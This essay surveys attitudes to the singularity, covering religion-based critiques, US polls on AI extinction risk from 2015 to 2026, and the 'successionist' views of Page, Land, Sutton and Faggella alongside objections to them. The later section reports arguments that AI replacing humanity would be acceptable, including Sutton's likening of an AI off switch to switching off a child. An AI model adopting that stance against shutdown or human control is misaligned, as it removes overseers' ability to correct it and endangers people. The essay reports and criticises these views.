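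Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, found that almost half of all respondents supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent. But 40% of the technoprogressives, and all the leftists who were not transhumanists, were indifferent or opposed to singularitarianism. Hughes thought left-wingers distrusted the movement because some of its wealthy libertarian supporters dismissed inequality and global warming as problems the singularity would solve. Yet 58% of the radical leftists supported singularitarianism, compared with 45% of everyone else, perhaps because the radicals already liked the idea of a sudden break with the existing order.

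About 190 of the respondents were technoprogressives. Even in a random sample of that size, the 40% would have a margin of error of about 7 points, and these respondents were volunteers from a readership that already cared about the subject. Hughes does not say how many of the leftists were not transhumanists, so "all" of them could mean only a few people. The figures also combine indifference with opposition. A respondent could be indifferent to singularitarianism as a movement and still care whether humanity survives.

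It is unclear what the supporters had in mind. Only 52% of them agreed that emerging technologies would cause abrupt, cataclysmic social change worldwide by 2050, compared with 31% of the others. Hughes pointed out that some people who expected a singularity thought any version but the one they preferred would be a disaster. An earlier reader poll is even less useful, because its software recorded only how popular each statement was relative to the others on the list. IEET's *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions* reported in 2009 that 6% agreed a singularity was certain before mid-century.

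### Testing the "rapture of the nerds"

The best-known version of the religious charge is the phrase "the Rapture for nerds". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction records that a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the singularity this. A critic in the Los Angeles Review of Books describes the phrase as clearly dismissive and ironic. By 2012, when Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used a version of it as the title of a novel, it had become a common way to dismiss the subject.

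One weakness of the charge is that an idea can resemble a religion without coming from one. Jones (2022), in *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, compares the mistake to seeing a wet driveway and concluding that it has rained, when a sprinkler could have done it. Writers can imagine catastrophe after reading about wars, without drawing on the Book of Revelation. Jones proposes that scholars should claim a religious influence only where a secular thinker explicitly mentions apocalyptic texts, figures or ideas. The Mormon transhumanists easily meet that standard, as does the futurist John Smart, who, according to Hughes, often compares his own forecast to the theology of the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is a harder case, because someone could think of it without knowing any scripture.

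The other gap in the argument is that a forecast can come from a religion and still be true. Even if Kurzweil had taken his forecast from the Book of Revelation, engineers might still build a superintelligence in 2045. He would have bad reasons for believing it, and other people would have to look for better ones. A longing for immortality can explain why a forecast attracts people, and it is a good reason to check their arithmetic, but it doesn't determine whether the forecast is right.

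Jones also draws on the philosopher Hans Blumenberg, who complained in the 1960s that critics used such labels to make modern ideas look illegitimate. First Things' *Transhumanism is Religion for Atheists* shows how loosely such labels can be applied. It treats a poll in which about 71% of IEET's readers were atheists or agnostics as further evidence that transhumanism is a religion, though it is hard to see what result would have counted against that conclusion.

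Later writers have repeated the charge with newer examples. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds six stages in stories about the end of the world: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Warnings about AI fit all six, and Thelot concludes that they matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". But one of Thelot's examples of a rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid. A real asteroid on course for Earth would fit the pattern just as well, and that would be a bad reason for governments to ignore it. Thelot also asks who gets to be saved, which is a better question for policy because it matters who would benefit from superintelligence whether or not the story resembles scripture.

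Farrell's *The Singularity is Nigh!*, an essay first published in The Economist in 2023, describes two rival sects, one that worships progress and one that fears godlike machines. As evidence for the first, he counts 113 uses of "we believe" in a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. His main complaint is that the quarrel pushes aside practical questions about AI, as when the organisers of a British summit on AI left them to a side event called the AI Fringe. But if superintelligence might kill everyone, a summit about it is not a distraction, and comparing the two sides to sects can't show whether the danger is real.

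Some critics attack the singularity as a film plot rather than as a religion. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, calls such plots "pulp singularities". In *The Terminator*, for example, a machine hates people and hunts them with robots. Eden argues that the serious hypotheses mostly reject this idea and concern machines that are indifferent to people. Thelot cites Bostrom's well-known example of a machine that might use up all the Earth's resources, including people, to make paperclips. Eden also complains that critics confuse a singularity in which machine superintelligence may threaten human existence with one in which people enhance themselves, which writers usually present as a utopia. Eden works for a think tank that wants policymakers to take the subject seriously. The distinctions are still sound, although they don't show that the serious hypotheses are correct.

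A more damaging objection is that belief in the singularity lacks evidence. Bringsjord (2011) compares this belief to fideism, the view that faith does not need reasons, and doubts that anyone should take fideists seriously in science and engineering. This objection does not depend on any likeness to the Rapture, and believers can answer it only with evidence. In 2011 they had mainly curves and thought experiments. By 2026 they could also point to measurements of AI speeding up AI research, such as METR's at Anthropic, though these are uncertain and do not show that the process will run away.

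Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, none of which came true. That record should make people wary of anyone who names a year, but it is biased, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. Predictions of paradise do not have this bias, because people would be alive to see whether they came true. Kurzweil's, for example, will have been wrong if people are still growing old after 2045.

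## 2014 to 2024: pollsters begin to ask about machines smarter than people

Up to 2013, almost all the evidence about attitudes to the singularity came from people who had sought out the subject, such as mailing-list members, conference-goers and the readers who answered Hughes's survey. Pollsters then began to question ordinary Americans, at first in very general terms. In 2014 Pew Research Center found that 59% of US adults expected technology to make life mostly better, while 30% expected it to make life mostly worse. But "technology" could mean anything from vaccines to phones, and someone who welcomed all of it could still dread a machine smarter than people. A year later, another pollster asked about AI and got much gloomier answers.

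### AI as a risk to the human race

The earliest poll listed in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) is by Monmouth University, whose interviewers phoned 1,005 adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015. They asked how worried people were that artificially intelligent machines could one day pose a risk to the human race's existence. Monmouth University's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that 44% of Americans were worried (16% very and 28% somewhat) and 55% were not (28% not too worried and 27% not at all).

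Three in ten respondents had never heard the term "artificial intelligence", so the interviewers explained that it meant computers that reason and decide much as people do, or "think for themselves". How much people had heard about recent developments made little difference to their worry, but 54% of those with a high-school education or less were worried, compared with 28% of college graduates.

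Monmouth also repeated a 1987 question from another firm, Cambridge Reports, about whether AI would do more good or more harm. Pessimism was already common in 1987, when 39% expected more harm and 20% expected more good. In 2015, 42% expected more harm, an increase that could easily be due to chance, but the share expecting more good had fallen to 11%, and more people than in 1987 expected equal amounts of both.

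### Zhang and Dafoe's survey

The most thorough early survey was by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at the University of Oxford. They ran it in June 2018 and published the results in January 2019. According to GovAI's *Appendix A*, YouGov interviewed 2,387 adults online and kept 2,000 whose gender, age, race and education matched a sample from a large government survey. It then weighted their answers, partly by how they had voted in 2016. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance, so they could not try many comparisons and report only the ones that looked significant.

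Pollsters began by asking about AI in general. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports a survey in which respondents read a definition of AI and five examples drawn at random from a list of 14. The list included translation and the diagnosis of disease, and examples like these probably made AI sound useful. In the survey, 41% supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, 28% neither supported nor opposed it, and 10% didn't know.

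Zhang and Dafoe then asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human today. This is close to AGI and well short of superintelligence. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that support fell to 31% and opposition rose to 27%.

The median respondent gave a 54% chance that such machines would exist by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. To compare these answers with those of AI researchers surveyed in 2016, Zhang and Dafoe fitted a curve to each person's three probabilities and averaged the curves. The public's combined forecast reached 50% in 2026 and the researchers' in 2061, although the researchers' survey used a stricter definition that required machines to beat all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that the definition could explain a gap this large.

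The 54% is less exact than it looks because Zhang and Dafoe generally replaced "don't know" with the average of everyone's answers, which may be why the median and the mean for 2028 are the same. Another 2018 survey also suggests that the public was less sure. The Brookings Institution, a US think tank, asked 2,021 people how likely robots were to take over most human activities within 30 years. According to AI Impacts, 52% said this was very or somewhat likely, 23% said it was not very likely and 25% were unsure. AI Impacts considers these timelines much longer than those in the GovAI survey.

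More respondents expected high-level machine intelligence to harm humanity than to help it. Asked about its overall long-run impact, 12% chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction, and 22% chose "on balance bad". Another 21% were neutral, 21% chose "on balance good", 5% chose "extremely good" and 18% didn't know. The catastrophe view therefore had more support than anything resembling the apocalypse view, but most people chose neither extreme.

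The AI researchers were more hopeful, giving an average probability of 27% to an extremely good outcome and 9% to an extremely bad one. These figures are not directly comparable with the public's, because the researchers divided their probability among the outcomes, while members of the public had to pick one. A member of the public who put the risk of extinction at 20% might still have chosen "on balance good".

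The outcome people expected accounted for only about half of the variation in their support for development (r = 0.69, r² ≈ 0.48). Although 34% expected harm, only 27% opposed development, so at least 7% expected harm but did not oppose development. They may have thought that nobody could stop the machines, or that the harm would be small. Some may not have cared, but there is no way to identify them from the survey.

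### AI among fifteen global risks

At the start of the survey, before defining AI, Zhang and Dafoe showed each respondent five of 15 possible global risks. They defined a global risk as an event that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Respondents estimated how likely each risk was to occur within ten years and rated its impact on a scale where 2 meant moderate and 3 meant severe.

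GovAI's *Appendix C* gives harmful consequences of AI an average likelihood of 45%, tied for the lowest with harmful consequences of synthetic biology. The average impact score for AI was 2.29, and only the failure to address climate change scored lower, at 2.25. Respondents rated natural disasters the most likely risk, at 69%, and weapons of mass destruction the most severe, at 3.04.

The order of the risks is more informative than the percentages. Taken literally, the 15 likelihoods imply that about eight of these disasters would happen within a decade. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that people may have chosen answers near the middle option on the scale, 40–60%.

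Zhang and Dafoe offered two explanations for AI's low position. Americans may not have thought AI very dangerous, or they may have expected the danger to be more than ten years away. The second explanation fits the 12% who expected an extremely bad outcome in the long run. Zhang and Dafoe also calculated that respondents must have seen about an 80% chance of high-level machine intelligence causing a global disaster if it were built within ten years. The calculation assumes that only such machines could cause a global disaster, which is doubtful because mass unemployment or cyberattacks could harm a tenth of the world without any machine reaching that level.

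A year earlier, Morning Consult had appeared to find the opposite. In its online poll of 2,200 people, 50% agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat and 31% disagreed. AI Impacts contrasts this with AI's place near the bottom of the GovAI ranking, and suggests that people call AI urgent when a pollster raises the possibility but do not carry that judgement over to other questions. People also tend to agree with statements that a pollster presents to them, and this tendency has less effect when they have to compare AI with hurricanes and nuclear weapons.

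### A chatbot, a letter and a statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the same day AI Impacts published its list of surveys. By January 2024 the list had 45 surveys, all but about ten of them from 2023. Two public appeals had given pollsters something specific to ask about. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. In May the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, issued a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of several leading AI companies, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

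Worry had risen before either appeal. In January 2023 Monmouth repeated its 2015 question with 805 adults, again by phone. This time 55% were worried about AI as an existential threat and 44% were not, the reverse of the 2015 result. With samples this size, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about 5 points, so the 11-point rise was probably real. Sixty per cent of respondents had heard of ChatGPT or similar systems, but Monmouth had not asked the question for nearly eight years, so worry could have risen at any time in between.

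In Pew's surveys, the share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in the summer of 2023. Pew did not ask about extinction here, but the rise suggests that people's feelings about AI changed quickly once chatbots were in the news.

Most people supported the proposed pause, although the level of support depended on what they had just read. In early April, YouGov asked 20,810 people about it after showing them a message in favour, and 69% supported a pause while 13% opposed it. In a follow-up about a week later with altered questions, 58% of 1,000 people supported it and 23% opposed it. The research organisation Rethink Priorities gave people arguments from both sides and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Support for the May statement varied similarly, from 55% in a YouGov poll in June to 70% in a July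 poll of voters for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution.

### Asking about the singularity by name

Morning Consult ran its poll on the singularity from 3 to 6 April 2023, less than two weeks after the letter. It asked whether existing AI tools were capable of "achieving AI singularity", which it defined as the point at which artificial general intelligence (AGI) exceeds human intelligence. Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023) found that 61% thought they were, with 16% answering "yes, definitely" and 45% "yes, probably". Seventy per cent thought existing tools could achieve AGI, 44% that they could become sentient and 61% that they could pose an existential threat to humans.

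The question's introduction probably raised these numbers. Respondents read that some technology companies claimed their AI had shown signs of AGI, and that well-known people in the industry had called for a pause. Two-thirds of the respondents had not used any AI application in the past month, and most had heard little or nothing about the singularity, so for many of them this introduction would have been their main source of information. They also had no "don't know" option. It is safer to read the 61% as the share of people who found the idea believable after reading that experts were alarmed.

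When Morning Consult asked how concerned people were about the singularity, 28% said they were very concerned, 30% somewhat concerned, 15% somewhat unconcerned and 10% very unconcerned. The other 17% chose "don't know / no opinion". The unconcerned quarter may include people who doubt the singularity will happen, people who welcome it and people who are indifferent, but Morning Consult did not ask for their reasons.

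People who used AI at least weekly were more likely than those who had never used it to think existing tools could reach the singularity (79% to 55%) and to be concerned about AGI (68% to 56%). Morning Consult suggested that regular users were more likely to have seen a chatbot make things up or claim to be human. In 2015 Monmouth had found roughly the reverse, with people who relied on technology a great deal less worried about AI than those who did not rely on it at all. But relying on technology is not the same as using a chatbot, and only 355 people in Morning Consult's sample used AI weekly.

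### How likely, how soon and how worrying

YouGov had just found that 46% of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race. Elsey and Moss (2023) pointed out in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* that the word "concerned" can cover likelihood, severity and worry. So in April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked separately how likely people thought extinction was and how much they worried in their daily lives.

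It recruited 2,523 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and used the answers of 2,444. Because Prolific's users are not typical Americans, the researchers estimated how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and place. They then predicted how people with each combination of these characteristics would answer, and weighted the predictions by each group's share of the US population. This works well if the people on Prolific resemble others with the same characteristics, which is hard to check.

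Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of US adults worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. While 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, only 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within 50. Worry was more closely related to expecting general harm than to expecting extinction, perhaps because harms such as losing a job are easier to imagine.

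The researchers also asked respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within ten years at least moderately likely, in case people were hiding their own views for fear of looking foolish. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, somewhat higher than the 9% who thought so themselves. Some people may have been reluctant to admit their fear, or they may just have overestimated other people's.

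Small changes in these questions had large effects, as results from 2023 show.

| Pollster, month and sample | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, March, 2,052 | Risk that AI makes humanity extinct in the next 100 years | Median answer 1% |
| Morning Consult, April, 2,203 | Whether existing AI tools can pose an existential threat | 61% said yes |
| YouGov, April, 1,000 | Concern that AI will cause human extinction | 46% concerned |
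| Rethink Priorities, April, 2,444 | Whether extinction from AI is likely within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April, 2,444 | The single most likely cause of human extinction | 4% chose AI |
| Rethink Priorities, June, 2,407 | Probability that AI leads to extinction by 2100 | Median answer 15% |

The two medians differ by a factor of 15 even though the periods are similar. Public First, a British polling company, offered six options, and 1% was the third lowest, so a person who wanted to give a moderate answer could easily choose it. The 4% is low because respondents could pick only one cause. Forty-two percent chose nuclear war, and anyone who feared both nuclear war and AI had to leave one out.

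Wording also affected whether people expected good or harm overall. Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected more harm than good. In January, Monmouth had found that only 9% expected more good, while 41% expected more harm and 46% equal amounts. Rethink Priorities offered finer gradations, such as "much more good", which may have drawn people away from the middle. It also noted that Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may bring a hostile machine to mind. It is unclear how firm any of these answers were, and Rethink Priorities itself worried about collecting "pseudo-opinions".

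### Allowing people to be unsure

In February 2024 Elon University, in North Carolina, published a poll that made it much easier for respondents to express uncertainty. The polling firm Ipsos had questioned 1,021 adults from 20 to 22 October 2023, using a panel it recruits by selecting phone numbers and addresses at random. Ipsos gives a computer and internet access to members who have none, so the sample depended less on weighting than Rethink Priorities' did.

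Elon University's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040* (2024) covered the effects of AI in general by 2040 and did not mention superintelligence. Of those polled, 17% expected AI's growing use to affect people's daily lives more positively than negatively, 29% more negatively, and 31% equally both ways, while 23% didn't know. People were most pessimistic about privacy, where 66% expected a mostly negative effect. They were more hopeful about healthcare, where 36% expected a mostly positive effect and 22% a negative one.

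Elon University asked whether people can design AI programs that consistently make decisions in people's best interest in complex situations, which is close to the central problem of building a safe superintelligence. The answers were 31% yes, 31% no and 38% not sure. "Not sure" was a sensible answer to a technical problem that specialists had not solved. If Elon had removed that option, as Morning Consult did for its questions about what AI tools could do, it would have had to report a majority or an even split, which would have hidden the uncertainty of the largest group.

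These surveys were all American. In Britain, YouGov also found more pessimism than optimism about human-level AI, with 43% thinking it would make society worse and 26% better.

### Asking the same question again

Two polls can give different results because the public changed its mind or because the pollsters asked different questions. Jason Jones, a sociologist, and Steven Skiena, a computer scientist, ruled out the second explanation by repeating their wording exactly when they asked about AGI, which they described as a computer system able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. They surveyed nearly 500 US adults in March 2021 and a separate group of nearly 500 in April 2023.

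*Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence* (Jones and Skiena, 2024) reports surveys from 2021 and 2023 in which respondents rated their agreement with three statements: that AGI could be built, that it should be built, and that it should have the same rights as a human being. Respondents agreed more strongly in 2023 than in 2021 that AGI could be built. In both years they agreed only weakly that it should be. Most disagreed that it should have human rights, and they disagreed more strongly in 2023.

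Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) reports no statistically significant change in opinion on whether AGI should be built, so there is no clear evidence that ChatGPT had put people off it. Support for building AGI was weaker than belief that it was possible. People had come to see AGI as more realistic without becoming noticeably more opposed to it, though samples of this size could have missed a small change.

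Jones and Skiena also recruited their 2023 respondents through Prolific, because Google had closed the survey service they used in 2021. Any difference between the two groups would look like a change over time. Responses to one statement did not change, which is mildly reassuring, since a more technology-minded sample would probably have been keener to build AGI as well as more confident that it was possible.

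From 2020 to 2022, Jones also asked Americans a simpler question every week. They rated how much they opposed or supported the development of AI from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), with 4 as the midpoint. The average on 14 April 2022 was 4.48 (95% confidence interval 4.12 to 4.83), and it had not been below 4 in any of the 82 weeks. Americans were mildly in favour of AI before ChatGPT.

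*Support for AI Development* (Jones 2024, updated June 2026) reports a survey that has run daily since 18 April 2024. A computer program recruits 11 new people each day, at a cost of about three dollars a day, to rate their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". Jones converts the seven possible answers to a scale from −3 to +3. The average fell from 0.99 over the first 30 days to 0.46 over the last 30, which ended on 31 May 2026. By then 8,551 people had taken part. Support had roughly halved but was still positive, and Jones concludes that stories of extreme change are wrong.

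The 2022 and 2024 scores can't safely be compared, because Jones had changed the wording from "oppose or support" to agreement with a supportive statement. The 2024 score of 0.99 corresponds to 4.99 on the older scale, half a point higher than in 2022, but people who tend to agree with whatever they read would push the newer score up.

The daily series uses constant wording, so it can show when support changed. Jones fitted two straight lines to the data and found that support rose by about 0.41 points a year until April 2025, then fell by about 0.98 points a year. On those estimates, support was back at its starting level by about September 2025. A researcher who had polled only in April 2024 and September 2025 would have found no change. Jones calls this analysis speculative, because averages of 11 people a day are noisy, and the two lines explain only about a quarter of the daily variation.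 He has published the individual answers so that others can try a different model.

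## People who would accept machines in humanity's place

The surveys of 2014 to 2024 asked Americans whether they feared AI and whether they supported its development, but not whether they would mind if machines took humanity's place. Most evidence about people who would accept this therefore comes from a few who hold that view and from their critics. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) traces the view back to Moravec, who wrote in 1987 that people could take pride in their machine descendants. Its most famous defender since then is probably Google co-founder Larry Page, although nearly all accounts of what he thinks come from other people.

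### Page's quarrel with Musk

At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Page argued that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution". The physicist Max Tegmark recalled the conversation in his book *Life 3.0*, and Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* repeats his account. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* quotes a New York Times description of an argument between Page and Musk. Page expected people to merge with intelligent machines, and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best won. Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity. Page then called him a "specieist", a person who favours humans over digital life. He was accusing Musk of prejudice, using a term that philosophers usually spell "speciesist" and apply to the treatment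 of animals.

Musk gave a blunter version under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which he had helped found, of betraying its non-profit mission. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had answered that this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Fortune (2026) reports that Musk traced OpenAI's existence to Page's insult.

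The most important difference between Tegmark's account and Musk's is that only Musk's has Page accepting that everybody might die. In Tegmark's, Page welcomes digital minds and thinks it wrong to restrain them. The headline of Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that Musk had a motive for remembering Page's view as he did. If Page expected people to merge with machines, he may also have thought that something of them would survive.

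Musk later moved closer to Page's view. In *Elon Musk sees humanity's purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* (2025), an Irish Times columnist was already objecting to the change. On 5 October 2026 Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer by loading the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects reactions to the post. One is from Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, who took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. This is a natural reading, but Musk did not write that people should die out, and a bootloader normally stays on the computer after loading the main system.

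Later that month, Fraga (2026) reported in *Musk admite que Larry Page pode estar certo sobre explorar a galáxia* that Musk had conceded Page might be right about self-copying robots exploring the galaxy by 2100. Someone could agree with that and still want people to keep living on Earth.

### Land and the accelerationists

The Irish Times columnist linked Musk's remarks to the English philosopher Nick Land. In 1994 Land wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", a line The New World quotes in a profile of him. Land's reasons had little to do with Page's. The philosopher Vincent Lê explained Land's reasons in *The no-human future*, an essay published in Aeon in June 2026.

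According to Lê, Land wanted to cure people of the belief that the universe revolves around them. Around 1988 he thought a revolution against capitalism would do this, but by 1993 he had decided that capitalism would do it better. He thought competition would never stop producing new technology and was likely to produce a superintelligence that would make human intelligence look limited and accidental. In 2010 the theorist Benjamin Noys coined the word "accelerationism" for the wish to make capitalism more extreme, on the principle of "the worse the better", and Land's philosophy has gone by that name ever since.

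Land finds the prospect joyous. In a passage in Mind Matters' *Future? There Is No Human Future, Dude… and That's Good!* (2026), Lê writes that Land is committed to an absolute and inhuman knowledge of reality, and that people can contribute only by getting out of the way. On this account, Land cares what happens because he values knowledge, but he doesn't need the machines to be happy, kind or even conscious. He might be satisfied with a machine that understood everything without feeling anything, which would horrify most other people who hold the successor view.

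Many people who now call themselves accelerationists want something else. Lê mentions white supremacists who use the word for terrorism intended to bring down society. He also describes effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement named in 2022 by two pseudonymous Twitter users, "Beff Jezos" and "Bayeslord". Its supporters think unrestricted competition and new technology can solve problems such as poverty, war and climate change. The investor Marc Andreessen identified with the movement and wrote in his manifesto that the "techno-capital machine" may be "the most pro-human thing there is".

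If Andreessen means this, he holds a version of the apocalypse view, in which people remain and enjoy a better world. So having "e/acc" in a profile doesn't show that someone supports human replacement. Those who don't support it may still share responsibility for it if Land's forecast is right and they speed it up.

### Sutton, Faggella and the "cheerful apocalyptics"

In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an essay by David A. Price about AI researchers who were untroubled by the idea that machines might push humanity aside. Price was used to two camps, optimists who thought developers could make AI serve human interests and "doomers" who wanted to stop development before AI killed everyone. Then he met people who asked, "what's the big deal, anyway?", and he called them the Cheerful Apocalyptics.

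He had first come across the idea in a post by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards, and in March 2025 he received the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* includes long passages of the interview. Sutton told Price that AIs differ from other inventions because they are like children, and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

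Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." He said most species go extinct eventually, and that people are the most interesting part of the universe now but might not always be. If people were "holding the universe back" from being the best it could be, he thought their extinction would be OK.

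That "if" is important because Sutton has put the point both more harshly and more gently. Yudkowsky and Soares quote a talk in which he imagined AIs taking over and killing everybody, and asked, "is it so bad?" But in September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people should seek change that is "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which an extermination could not be. The most charitable reading is that Sutton hopes for a peaceful succession and could reconcile himself to a violent one.

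He also told Patel that succession to AI, or to people enhanced by AI, was inevitable, for four reasons. There is no consensus about how to run the world, and no organisation that can impose one. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. They will not stop at the human level. And over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Patel agreed with all of this, but the lack of consensus about how to run the world does not show that succession is inevitable. Governments can agree to ban one thing without agreeing about much else, as they did with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

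A sound argument that something will happen doesn't settle whether people should be glad of it. Sutton seems to accept this, since he told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to celebrate AIs as offspring or be horrified by them. In favor of celebrating, he said that people should avoid a feeling of "entitlement" to the future just because they were here first, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad". At an event described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* covers his political case. By February 2026, in the abstract of a talk called *The future of AI*, he was recommending that people embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of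 adventure".

Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, thinks the purpose of developing advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humankind, and he interviews researchers about what would make one worthy. Sutton was a guest on his podcast, in an episode called *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. Faggella told Price that humans, or "opposable thumbs", would not be the home of all moral value until the end of the universe. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) writes that Faggella speaks of "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life, and believes people are morally obliged to create a species better than their own and make way for it. Shapiro used to hold a similar view but no longer does.

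Because Faggella would accept only "worthy" machines, he could object as strongly as any safety researcher if engineers were about to release one that cared about nothing worthwhile. Price accused the whole group of believing that might makes right. That seems a fair description of Page's wish to let the best minds win, but it fits Faggella less well, because he wants to know whether the winner deserves to win.

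### The argument and where critics reject it

Land aside, these people rely on roughly the same argument:

1. Value lies in minds, whatever they are made of, and not in belonging to a particular species.
2. Machine minds may have more of whatever makes minds valuable.
3. Machines are humanity's children, and parents do not own their children's future.

They conclude that people should not stand in the way if machines take over.

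Musk denied the first premise when he told Page that he cared about humans more than AI. He did not have to show that humans are better. Most parents would save their own child from a fire before a stranger's, and few think they need to prove that their child is more valuable. But this loyalty would not entitle them to hurt the stranger's child for fun. Similarly, a preference for humanity could justify keeping people alive without justifying cruelty to a machine that can suffer.

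Yudkowsky and Soares write that they care about "the welfare of minds in general", including minds that run on transistors, and they want humanity to build superintelligence one day. But they deny that the machines companies are on course to build would be valuable. A superintelligence, they argue, might not be conscious. Even if it were, it would probably not want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds, because most possible minds do not care about that. It would take the resources it wanted and prevent any other civilisation from developing nearby.

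Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI kills everyone on Earth and then the young of alien species. It uses galaxy after galaxy to stage puppet shows that satisfy drives it picked up in training. The shows are very complex, since no two puppets ever speak alike, but nobody is watching. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* tells a similar story about a machine that makes paperclips, is not conscious and has no interest in art or philosophy. Either machine could win a contest between intelligences, but even Faggella would probably see no value in a universe that contained only its products.

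Yudkowsky now accepts the view Bostrom put to him in 1998, that intelligence does not bring good values with it. The weak point in his current argument is the phrase "most possible minds", because engineers do not pick minds at random. They train them largely on human writing, which might pass on some human values. Nobody can be sure that it will, though, and everyone could die if that assumption is wrong.

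People who want worthy successors also have a reason to wait for them. Suppose a good machine civilisation would last a billion years and be equally valuable in each of them. Delaying it by a century would lose one ten-millionth of its value. If hurrying made a worthless outcome one percentage point more likely, the expected loss would be a hundredth of the value, 100,000 times as much. On these assumptions, hurrying would be better only if waiting were itself very dangerous, as Yudkowsky thought in 1999, when he expected nanotechnology to kill everyone first.

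Yudkowsky and Soares add that wiping out humanity would be "a grotesque tragedy in its own right", however good the machines were. The three premises don't answer this objection, because they are about the value of new minds and the objection is about killing people already alive. Even for someone who cares only about total value, the premises don't justify the killing. If 100 billion machine minds were each worth as much as a person, a world that also contained today's 8.3 billion people would be worth 108.3 billion, and a world without them only 100 billion. Killing the people would raise the total only if the resources they used could support more than 8.3 billion extra machine minds.

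The philosopher Émile Torres expects the new rulers to reason in this way. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes a "replacement view", in which superior beings supplant people, from a "coexistence view", in which both survive. Torres considers coexistence totally implausible, because people would be useless to these beings and would use up resources the beings wanted. Torres mainly objects that the label "AI successionism" covers only those who want separate machines to displace people. Torres thinks that many others in Silicon Valley want to become superhuman themselves, for instance by uploading their minds, and that ordinary humans would die out as a result.

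Torres calls this whole group "pro-extinctionist", which goes too far. Torres concedes that one person on the list, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, would probably never say publicly that humanity should die out. The label depends on Torres's forecast of what would happen next. Someone who wants to upload their mind and sincerely hopes that everyone else will be fine may be reckless without favouring extinction.

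In an earlier article, *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), Torres compared such hopes to twentieth-century eugenics, whose supporters ranked groups of people. The comparison is a warning about the second premise, since people who rank minds by worth have done terrible things on that basis. Torres began with the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated for a long time when an interviewer asked if he would prefer the human race to endure. But Thiel then said yes and talked about transforming human bodies and minds, so his hesitation is weak evidence that he wants people to disappear.

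Torres also points out that a tiny community has enormous power over everyone's future. This weakens the comparison with parents, because a couple who have a child do not usually put their neighbours' lives at risk. Patel told Sutton that he would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis even though they would be human, and that parents who don't plan their children's careers still try to give them good values. The comparison also supports less freedom for machines than Sutton suggests, because although parents can't turn off a grown-up child, the police will try to stop one who starts killing people.

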